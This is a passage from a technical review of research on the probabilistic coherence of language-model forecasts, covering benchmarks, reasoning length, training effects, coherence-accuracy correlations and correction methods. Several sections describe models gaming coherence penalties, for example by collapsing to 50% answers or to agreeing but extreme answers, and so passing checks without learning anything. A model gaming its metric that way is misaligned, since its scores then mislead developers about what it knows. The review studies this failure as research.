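| 8 billion | 0.244 | 40% | 0.498 |
| 70 billion | 0.286 | 28% | 0.625 |

The rates in the middle column have standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, and the three models come from different releases of Llama, so the differences between models in the first two columns mean little. In the last column, sensitivity to rewording unexpectedly rises with model size. The paper reports this trend correctly in one passage but describes smaller models as more sensitive in another.

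The trend may be partly an artifact of how Matta and colleagues measured confidence, as the share of sixteen answers that agree. A weak model that gives many different answers will have low confidence under every wording, so its confidence can't vary much between wordings. A stronger model may give the same answer all sixteen times under one wording and only eight times under another.

### Longer reasoning

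Among models that reason, more reasoning doesn't seem to make forecasts more coherent. In the Potash test, the two most coherent models used the least reasoning, about 400 tokens per answer for GPT-6.1 Sol and 500 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used between 4,400 and 7,200 tokens and were less coherent. DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was the third most coherent. Running the whole test cost $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 with Grok 4.7.

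Comparing different models can't show whether longer reasoning affects consistency, because the models differ in much more than how long they reason. Potash therefore also looked at each model separately. Problems that drew longer reasoning had larger residuals for Claude Haiku 5.5 (correlation 0.25) and smaller ones for GPT-6.1 Sol (correlation −0.22). But a positive correlation doesn't mean that the extra reasoning made the answers less consistent, because a hard problem can lead a model both to reason for longer and to answer less consistently.

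To remove the effect of difficulty, Potash compared the three wordings of the same problem. If longer reasoning improved coherence, the residual should tend to be smallest under the wording where the model used the most tokens. The seven correlations between token use and residual ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none differed significantly from zero.

This is the best available evidence on reasoning length, but it rests on 83 sets of answers per model, and for some models the data still fit a modest effect in either direction. It also uses only the differences in reasoning length that happened to arise between wordings. Potash didn't run any model with reasoning turned off, or compare one model's coherence at low and high reasoning settings.

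Matta and colleagues compared an old model, Llama-3-8B, with and without reasoning by adding "Let's think step by step" to its questions. The average gap from the product rule fell 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144, but the spread across wordings hardly changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. If each version answered about 35 two-step questions, as the paper's standard errors suggest, the drop in the product-rule gap is only about twice its standard error.

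The pattern resembles the one for o1-mini. In both cases, reasoning was associated with better results on the product rule, which requires calculation, but it didn't make answers stable under rewording. The stock test also fits this pattern if GPT-OSS-120B did well because it could count. Reasoning helps a model do calculations that make its answers agree, but on questions of judgment, the model can reason carefully in two sessions and still reach different estimates.

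### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. People may prefer confident answers, so this training could distort a model's probabilities. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that NVIDIA trained further with RLHF. On average, Nemotron's probabilities deviated from the product rule by 15% more than Llama's.

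This is weak evidence that RLHF harms coherence. A 15% difference is well within the uncertainty for samples of this size. The comparison also may not isolate RLHF. The original model is Llama-3.1-70B according to the text, but its reported scores match those listed elsewhere in the paper for Llama-3.3-70B, a later release. Meta had already trained its chat models on human preferences, so the test measures at most the effect of further preference training.

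### Training on forecasting

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 2028 questions before and after training it to forecast. Both tests used the same model and questions, so the training should account for any difference beyond chance.

The training data came from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model turned the articles into questions, and another removed bad questions and hints that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained. Most asked for a name or a place, such as the name of the next prime minister of Ukraine. The model being trained had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

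For an open-ended question, a correct guess with stated probability q earned 1 point plus 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong guess earned −q². A correct guess at 30% therefore earned 1.51, while a wrong guess lost 0.09 at 30% and 0.81 at 90%. For a yes/no question, the reward was minus the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The model answered each question eight times, and the training reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

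These rewards score each answer separately, so the model never lost points when its probabilities for an event and its complement didn't add up to 100%. Any gain in coherence was a side effect of learning to forecast.

| Check | Log-market score before | After | Change | Change on the frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
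| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but the table doesn't support those figures. Averaging the ten checks gives the 15% and 4% shown here.

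Nine of the ten log-market scores fell, and without the negation score the overall drop would have been 25%. The trained model's average of 0.026 is slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.029 on the same questions.

The largest percentage drops call for some caution because a few large errors can dominate an average. If a model gives a conjunction 95% and one of its parts 5%, that set scores about 1.7. With 300 sets per check, eliminating two or three such errors would lower the And average from 0.016 to 0.004. The paper doesn't report failure rates or margins of error for this test, so the training may have improved many forecasts slightly or eliminated a few large errors.

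On the Or check, the trained model improved on the log-market score but got worse on the frequentist metric. The log-market score depends mostly on the largest violations, while the frequentist metric gives small ones more weight, so the trained model probably made fewer large violations but more small ones.

The negation result is the most surprising, since negation is the simplest of the ten rules. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the model became more stable under rewording at the same time. Its negation score went from about one and a half times its paraphrase score before training to three times afterward, so opposite questions in particular had become harder for it.

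Training on open-ended questions may have taught the model to give low probabilities. In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B answered only about 19% of such questions correctly before training and 22% afterward, so a well-calibrated probability for its best guess is usually low. If this tendency carried over to yes/no questions and lowered every answer by five points, an event and its complement that once totaled 100% would total 90%. The AndOr check would be unaffected, because it adds two probabilities and subtracts two. The But check adds two and subtracts one, and its result was too high in early models, so lower answers could improve it.

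That would fit the pattern in the table, but it is only a guess. The scores don't show whether the model's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to more or less than 1, but the raw forecasts would. Chandak and colleagues also trained Llama and Gemma models on the same data but reported coherence only for Qwen3-8B, so the problem with negation may be specific to that model.

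## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

The link between coherence and accuracy is partly mathematical. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. De Finetti began this work with squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they state the probability they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper.

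Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its complement. Exactly one of them will happen, so the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52. If the forecaster had given 50% to each, the squared errors would add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whichever one happened.

Usually more than one coherent forecast does better. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives 95% to one event and only 55% to a second event that the first implies. They compare this with a coherent forecast of 60% and 90%. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both:

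| What happens | Total squared error, 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only the second | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. This also follows from the theorem, since no coherent forecast loses to another forecast in every possible outcome.

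The proof treats the forecasts as the coordinates of a point, and each possible outcome as another point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast point to the point for the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they fill the region between those points. Moving a forecast from outside this region to the nearest point in it brings the forecast closer to every outcome point, and reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. For the pair of 60% answers, the reduction is at least 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, which matches the difference between 0.52 and 0.50.

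The result depends on the scoring rule being proper. Absolute error isn't proper, because someone who believes 60% expects a smaller error by announcing 65% (0.47 instead of 0.48). The two 60% answers have a total absolute error of 0.4 + 0.6, or 1, and no coherent pair has a total below 1 in both outcomes. Continuity matters less, since Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced it with a weaker condition and proved that this condition is the best possible.

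### Comparing two forecasters

The theorem doesn't imply that the more coherent of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose Ann gives a 90% chance of rain and a 20% chance of no rain, while Ben gives 30% and 70%. Only Ben is coherent. If it rains, Ann's total squared error is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.98. Ann's nearest coherent forecast, 85% and 15%, would have had an error of 0.045, only 0.005 lower than her actual error. Her error was 0.93 lower than Ben's because she made a better guess about the weather.

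The guaranteed gain from correcting a small violation is also very small, because it is a squared distance. If the probabilities of an event and its complement total 102%, the theorem guarantees a gain of only 0.0002.

The guarantee applies to the whole set of answers, so a single answer can get worse. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Moving both to 45% removes the violation, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

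### Correlations across models

Whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate is therefore an empirical question. Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters, which were different versions of their 2024 models, many run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on questions with known answers. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

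In the table, 1 means violations predict Brier scores perfectly, and a negative number means more incoherent forecasters were more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster would pass the check by answering 50% to every question.

| Check | Website questions, log-market | Website questions, frequentist | News questions, log-market | News questions, frequentist | 50% to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
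| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | passes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | passes |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | passes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | passes |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | passes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | fails |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | fails |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | fails |
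| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | passes |
| All checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | |

The product rule (Cond) has the highest correlation on the website questions, 0.92, and a correlation of 0.71 on the news questions. The correlation for negation falls from 0.60 on the website questions to −0.36 on the news questions, so a tester who relied on negation alone could have ranked the forecasters backwards.

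With at most 14 forecasters left, many of these correlations could be due to chance. Two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above 0.53 or below −0.53 about one time in twenty, so −0.36 isn't good evidence that models with less coherent forecasts are more accurate. The effective number of forecasters is even smaller because several are the same model with a different prompt. The product rule's two correlations are too high to dismiss as chance, but they come from the same forecasters, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

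The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of check. For ExpEvidence on the website questions, the correlation is 0.20 using the log-market score and 0.77 using the frequentist metric for the same forecasts. A few extreme contradictions can dominate the log-market average, which may explain the difference.

The last column suggests one reason why some checks predict accuracy better than others. On the news questions, the three checks that an uninformative forecaster fails have the highest log-market correlations. A model whose forecasts are too close to 50% will break these three rules and get a poor Brier score, so the checks may be detecting excessive caution as well as bad logic. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the But check has a correlation of only 0.20.

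General ability is a likely cause of both coherence and accuracy. A stronger model may make fewer logical slips and also know more about the world, without either causing the other. As a baseline, Paleka and colleagues used the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. Those error rates correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The log-market score for all ten checks had only slightly higher correlations, 0.62 and 0.49, and the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real. The product rule is the best candidate for a check that predicts accuracy better than general ability does, but its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated because it is the best result out of ten.

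Differences in training cutoff could also hide part of a real relationship between coherence and accuracy, because a strong model with an early cutoff can have a worse Brier score than a weaker model with more recent information.

### The stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between coherence and accuracy in their stock test. Their rankings of 15 models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 and separated 32 of the 105 pairs of models, while guaranteed profit separated 101.

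A low Brier score on this test mostly requires knowing how often returns fall in each range and not adding errors to those frequencies. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave each range its bell-curve probability and ignored everything else would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Errors added to the frequencies make forecasts both incoherent and inaccurate, so the link between coherence and accuracy here doesn't show that coherence reveals which models understand the stock market.

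The theorem gives a lower limit for part of this effect. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, had a mean profit of 0.199, so at least one of its 14 answers had to change by about that much to make them coherent. Coherent forecasts would therefore have improved its Brier score by at least 0.199² / 14, or 0.0028, whatever the stocks did. That is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models. The actual improvement could be larger.

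Some of the models may also have memorized the outcomes, since their training cutoffs fall after the dates in the test. Memorization would make a model look both accurate and coherent, but the Brier scores are too close to the bell-curve forecaster's for it to have helped much.

The same is apparently true of people. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports that people who keep their probabilities coherent across related questions are more accurate on each one. It adds that giving these people more weight in a crowd forecast can beat a simple average by as much as 30%.

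### Finding doubtful answers

Potash tested whether each model's less coherent answers were also less accurate, which he could do because every problem in his study had an exact answer. For each model, he compared the size of the residual (the gap between the direct answer and the answer implied by the model's other forecasts) with the direct answer's error. All seven models tended to make larger errors where their residuals were larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Differences in general ability between models can't explain these correlations, because each was calculated within a single model.

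| | Rank correlation | Mean error, residual at most 0.1 | Mean error, residual above 0.5 | Answers with a residual above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
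| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

The errors are measured in log-odds. If the correct answer is 50%, an error of 0.24 means answering about 56% or 44%, and an error of 1.15 means answering about 76% or 24%. On average, then, Grok's coherent answers were fairly close and its incoherent ones were badly wrong.

Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. The residual can't exceed the sum of the two estimates' errors, so a large residual means that at least one estimate has a large error. For example, if two estimates of the same probability are 1.0 apart, they can't both be within 0.4 of the truth. Even if a model's two estimates had unrelated random errors of the same typical size, the residual would have a rank correlation of roughly 0.4 with the direct answer's error. The observed correlations are at or above that level, so they don't require any deeper connection between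 coherence and knowledge.

The mechanical link between coherence and accuracy is enough for someone using the forecasts. A user can ask for a probability directly and also calculate it from parts asked for separately. If the two results are very different, the user knows that at least one is wrong without waiting for the outcome. With a hidden variable that has two possible values, this check takes five questions instead of one.

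Comparing the direct and implied answers doesn't show which one to keep. On Gemini's most incoherent problems, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku it was closer only 28% of the time, so replacing Haiku's direct answers would usually have made them worse. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. This method therefore finds fewer of a model's mistakes the more coherent the model is. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large residuals in 130 answers, yet its average error across all 130 was 0.34.

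### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks by treating every basic question as a separate coin flip. It gives 50% to each event and each complement, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B", and 50% to "B given A". To produce these answers, it only has to understand "not", "and", "or" and "if". Its Brier score on the basic questions is 0.25, the same as that of a forecaster who answers 50% to everything and fails three of the checks.

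*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies 50 rules to classification questions, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. It counts the share of tests in which a model's probabilities stay within 0.05 of what the rule requires, then averages these shares over five groups of rules. The 21 real models scored from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A reference model that ignored the text and spread its probability equally over the available answers scored 89.4, higher than any of the real models, although its accuracy was only 39.8%. It lost points on rules that compare questions with different numbers of possible answers. For example, it gives an option 25% on a list of four but 50% when asked whether that option is correct.

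Real models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in coherence. Among the 14 models built like ordinary text generators, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The questions were about a text supplied to the model, not about the future, but a coherence score doesn't measure accuracy in either setting.

The danger is greater if developers train models to pass coherence checks. In a model not trained for coherence, a low violation score may result from careful reasoning or good knowledge. Once training rewards a low score directly, a model can instead become more like the coin-flip forecaster, and its score then no longer reflects what it knows. Paleka and colleagues warn about this and suggest having a second model invent checks that the first is likely to fail. A question about three rival candidates would catch the coin-flip forecaster,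 but no coherence check can catch a model that is coherent but wrong about the world. Andrews therefore proposes coherence penalties as a supplement to other evaluation and training methods.

A forecasting system can also become more consistent by using its earlier answers. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* describes a feature that compares each new forecast with previous ones on related subjects. The documentation advises users to turn the feature off when they run the same question several times, because later runs move toward earlier ones. If the first answer was wrong, the later ones will agree with it more closely without being more accurate. Anyone testing such a system for coherence would also have to turn the feature off.

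A test is no longer useful for comparing forecasters once nearly all of them pass it. FutureSearch says nearly all frontier agents already pass simple logical checks.

### FutureSearch's worldview test

FutureSearch designed its own test to find contradictions that no logical rule covers. In the earlier example, an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria break no rule but are absurd together. FutureSearch suggests raising the first probability a little and lowering the second a lot.

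In the test, a reviewing model corrects a large set of forecasts in this way. FutureSearch then calculates how far the forecasts moved on average per question. Forecasts that already fit together need little revision, so a lower number is better.

FutureSearch tried this on nine agents that had each answered the same 1,430 yes/no questions about May and June 2026. The agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. The reviewing model worked in date order, so it never used later questions to revise earlier forecasts.

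Agents that needed less revision tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between revision and Brier score across the nine agents. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 percentage points per question, and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. The revision measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents by more than chance, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

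The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference in their accuracy, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions. After 1,430 questions, Brier scores still couldn't separate the four agents just behind the leader. Coherence tests are appealing because they don't require outcomes, so they could show a developer much sooner whether a change to an agent had helped.

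Nine agents are a small sample, however, and several use the same model. FutureSearch's tests found no sign that Opus 5 knew the outcomes, but FutureSearch treats first place as provisional because the model's training data runs up to May 2026. Most of the benchmark's questions have no related questions to compare them with, so the averages depend on the minority of forecasts that the reviewing model changed.

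More fundamentally, the test doesn't measure coherence alone. Recognizing that 7% is too high for Austria takes some knowledge of Russia, Austria and NATO, so the revisions partly reflect how far the reviewing model's own forecasts differ from the agent's. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, its forecasts will differ most from those of the worst agents, and revision will predict accuracy even among agents whose forecasts are equally coherent. A competent reviewing model should also lower a 50% forecast that Russia will invade Austria, and doing so would be a judgment about accuracy. FutureSearch nevertheless says that an agent answering 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent by this standard.

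Having the same model review each forecast alone, without the related questions, could separate the two effects. If those revisions predicted accuracy just as well, comparing the questions would add nothing. The actual revisions improved the average Brier score for all nine agents, though for five of them the gain was within the margin of error. This improvement would be expected whether the reviewing model was removing contradictions or adding its own knowledge.

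The difference between logical checks and a reviewing model's judgment matters most for distant events. Logical checks work equally well at any distance, since the probabilities of an event and its complement must total 100% whatever the date. A reviewing model's judgment of which combinations are absurd may be much less reliable for events decades away. FutureSearch argues that its measure works for 30-year questions as well as 30-day ones because it needs no outcomes, and calls consistency the best signal available for forecasts that nobody can grade in time. But the questions behind its results resolved within weeks or months, as did those of Paleka and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar compared coherence with accuracy only for the next day's returns.

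## Making forecasts more coherent

Someone who needs coherent forecasts can correct a model's answers afterwards or train the model to contradict itself less. Correction works with any model, even one the user can't retrain, but it requires answers to a set of linked questions. Training costs more, but it can improve the answer to a single question. Among the simplest remedies, putting all the questions in one query almost removed the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, while averaging repeated answers helped only modestly.

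### Correcting a set of answers

Suppose a model gives three candidates chances of 70%, 42% and 3%, which add up to 115%. Taking five percentage points from each would leave the third at −2%, so the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is 64%, 36% and 0%, with six points taken from each of the first two. This lowers the total squared error by at least 0.0081, whichever candidate wins.

But the corrected forecast gives the third candidate a 0% chance, and a forecaster who gives the winner 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Correcting with the logarithmic market maker avoids this, so it is safer when unlikely outcomes matter. It multiplies every candidate's odds, p / (1 − p), by the same factor, here about 0.73, and gives 63%, 35% and 2%.

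Neither method can tell which answer was wrong, so both can make an accurate forecast worse.

A user can also enforce just some of the rules. Dragonevskiy proves that this still lowers the total squared error in every outcome, at least for rules that only add and subtract probabilities. But a lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers. When Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's answers about real-world facts, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same statement in two ways. If a model gives 60% to one wording of a true statement and 30% to the other, moving both to 45% reduces the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605. But both answers are then below 50%, so both count as wrong instead of just one.

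### ArbitrageForecaster

A user who asks a single question has no set of answers to correct. Paleka and colleagues therefore built ArbitrageForecaster, which creates the set itself:

1. It writes questions linked to the original one by some check, such as a paraphrase.
2. It asks the model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question as its forecast.
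4. It can repeat the process, using the corrected forecaster in place of the model in step 2.

For paraphrases, step 3 amounts to averaging the log-odds of the answers. When ArbitrageForecaster applies several checks in a row, it gives the current forecast more weight each time, because that forecast already combines several answers.

One pass of ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster averages 50% and 60% to get about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it averages 60% and 70% to get about 65%. The two corrected answers are still about ten points apart because ArbitrageForecaster compared each question with a different paraphrase.

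Repeating the correction narrows the gap. If every further paraphrase also gets 70%, a second round gives about 60% and 68%. Paleka and colleagues prove that the corrected answers eventually agree if the model's answers along the chain of paraphrases settle on some value between 0% and 100%. The corrected answers then settle on that same value, here 70%, and the model's answer to the original wording has a weight of only one sixteenth after four rounds. Complements should cause less trouble, since negating a question twice usually gives something close to the original.

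Paleka and colleagues tested four versions with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average log-market scores on news questions before correction and after four rounds of correction. The ExpEvidence version brought in a new related event each round instead of correcting its already corrected answers.

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
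| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| AndOr | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
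| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each version reduced violations of the checks it used. Correcting against Negation cut the failure rate on that check from 43% to 9%, and adding Paraphrase didn't undo the gain. But the Negation version made forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that correction doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

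The damage from Negation probably comes from the quality of the extra answers. This version gives the model's answer to a negated question as much weight as its answer to the original, so if the model handles negated questions badly, the correction adds errors. The negation of "A and B" is especially awkward to read, and the failure rate on the And check rose from 20% to 65%.

The ExpEvidence version did better than the overall conclusion suggests, since its average scores fell on all ten checks and its Brier score improved. But its failure rate on Negation rose from 43% to 53%, so it seems to have removed large contradictions while leaving more small ones. The accuracy gain could also come from combining more forecasts. Comparing this version with a model that considers the same related questions before answering, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, would help show whether it does.

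Cost is the other problem. One round of all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, 21 to make forecasts and 28 to write the linked questions. Four rounds take 49⁴ calls, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, at GPT-4o-mini's prices, one round would cost two cents per question and four rounds would cost $2,500. The conditional checks also can't be repeated in this way, because that would produce questions such as "A given (B given C)", which probability theory doesn't define.

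### Training against a penalty

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit per unit staked as a training penalty as well as a measure. The usual way to apply a penalty is to train the model to minimize

ordinary loss + λ × guaranteed profit,

where λ sets how much coherence counts.

If the logical relations between events are known in advance, as in the stock test, the penalty can be computed without outcomes or human ratings. Andrews recommends describing the same events in several ways, so that the penalty also applies when forecasts for different wordings contradict each other.

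The profit changes smoothly with the answers, so training that uses it as a penalty can reward small improvements. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its complement, the penalty is 0.10, and lowering either answer by one percentage point reduces it by 0.005. The penalty therefore pushes both answers down equally, even if only one of them was too high.

Andrews reports no experiment but cites earlier evidence that training can improve coherence, including Chandak and colleagues' finding that training Qwen3-8B on forecasting alone reduced violations by 15% overall.

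Dragonevskiy did train models against such a penalty, using factual statements instead of forecasts. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A control version learned only to judge statements whose truth was known. Another version was also penalized whenever a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from its answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The median guaranteed profit on complement pairs was 0.003 for this version and 0.331 for the control.

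However, two of the four training runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that the model could collapse either by moving every answer to 50% or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Either way, it avoided the penalty without learning anything about the statements.

Dragonevskiy then added a term for the squared error on statements of known truth. Over ten runs, the median profit on complement pairs was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for the control, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.8% compared with 83.2%. The new term alone reduced the profit on complement pairs to 0.118 but didn't make the two formats agree better, so the penalty also contributed to the improvement. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with the same settings, one of four runs still collapsed, but adjusting the settings prevented this in four later runs.

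In forecasting, these known statements would correspond to questions that have already resolved. A developer can measure the penalty without knowing any outcomes, but would probably still need some to train with it safely.

### Training on regrouped options

The most detailed results from training for coherence come from questions about images. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (November 2026), Noh, Hong and Kang studied the d3 family of vision decision models, which look at an image and give a probability to each option in a list. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one of these models gave 98% to the correct answer, "upper left". When the list combined "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option only 31%.

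This was an extreme case of a general pattern. The smallest model gave the 3,427 combined options an average of 11.5 points less than the sum of their parts. In 31% of cases, it gave the combined option at least five points less than the most likely part alone.

Their training method, CORE, presents each question in several forms by reordering the options, merging some of them, splitting the list into groups, dropping an option, or borrowing one from another question. The targets for all these versions come from a single distribution over the original options, which gives 70% weight to the untrained model's own answer and 30% to a slightly softened version of the correct one.

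Suppose the untrained model gives three options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first is correct. The targets are then 71%, 21.5% and 7.5%. If a regrouped question merges the first and third options, the target for the merged option is 78.5%. CORE samples answers from the model and rewards each one by

log(target probability) − log(model's probability).

If the model gives the merged option only 40%, the reward for choosing it is 0.67, so training raises its probability. Options whose probability is already above their target get a negative reward. Training the model to match the targets directly, without sampling, worked about equally well, so the benefit comes from the shared targets.

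Noh and colleagues measure partition violation as the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make a regrouped answer match the original one, in percentage points. These are the results for the smallest model, which has 0.85 billion parameters:

| | Partition violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8 | 60.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 19.3 | 66.6% |
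| Most coherent alternative, trained on the regrouped questions | 9.4 | 68.9% |
| CORE | 5.8 | 67.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but less coherent, because it raised the model's confidence on each question separately. CORE reduced the violation to between 4.1 and 5.8 points at all five model sizes, up to 26 billion parameters, and raised accuracy by 3.2 to 6.3 points. Some other methods were more accurate than CORE, but none tested on the smallest model beat it on both accuracy and coherence.

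The smallest model's average probability for its top answer hardly changed, from 63.7% to 63.8%, so CORE didn't achieve this by making the model less confident. Even without any correct answers in the targets, the violation fell to 5.5 points and accuracy rose to 64.3%. Accuracy probably rose because it includes the regrouped questions. A model that recognizes "upper left" but rejects "upper left or bottom right" gets the second question wrong, and becoming coherent corrects that mistake without the model learning anything new about the image. Most of the accuracy gain also depended on training with questions from the same benchmarks. After training on a different collection of images, the model's violation still fell to 8.3 points, but its accuracy was only 62.2%.

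CORE's basic method could work for forecasts. A developer could ask a model for the probability that each of five candidates will win an election, ask separately about groups of those candidates, and train the model to bring each group's probability closer to the sum of its members' probabilities. CORE doesn't need correct answers, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for the election. But Noh and colleagues tested only image questions. The difference may matter because the d3 models produce all their probabilities in one step, while many forecasting models reason at length and then write a number that can change from run to run. CORE also treats the untrained model's answer to the original list as the standard for every other version, so if that answer is badly wrong, training spreads the error to the other versions.

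The image questions also covered a narrow set of relations. Every combined option listed its parts, as in "X or Y", but a forecasting question might ask whether a Democrat will win without naming the Democrats. CORE's results don't show whether the model would recognize "a Democrat" as a group of candidates. The training didn't cover conditional probabilities either.

### Self-training in an artificial language

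An earlier experiment made models more coherent by training them on text they had written themselves. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) invented a language in which sentences could only give the order of two items out of 200, such as "a comes before b". For each of 60 collections of text, 15 simulated authors wrote about their own orderings, which partly agreed. Every text was consistent, but the authors contradicted each other.

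Betz and Richardson trained a small language model from scratch on each collection. They measured its belief in a statement by hiding the word for "before" or "after" and reading the probability the model gave each word. The models satisfied the complement rule but often broke a condition that follows from the product rule. Their answers also changed with the order of the evidence, which should make no difference.

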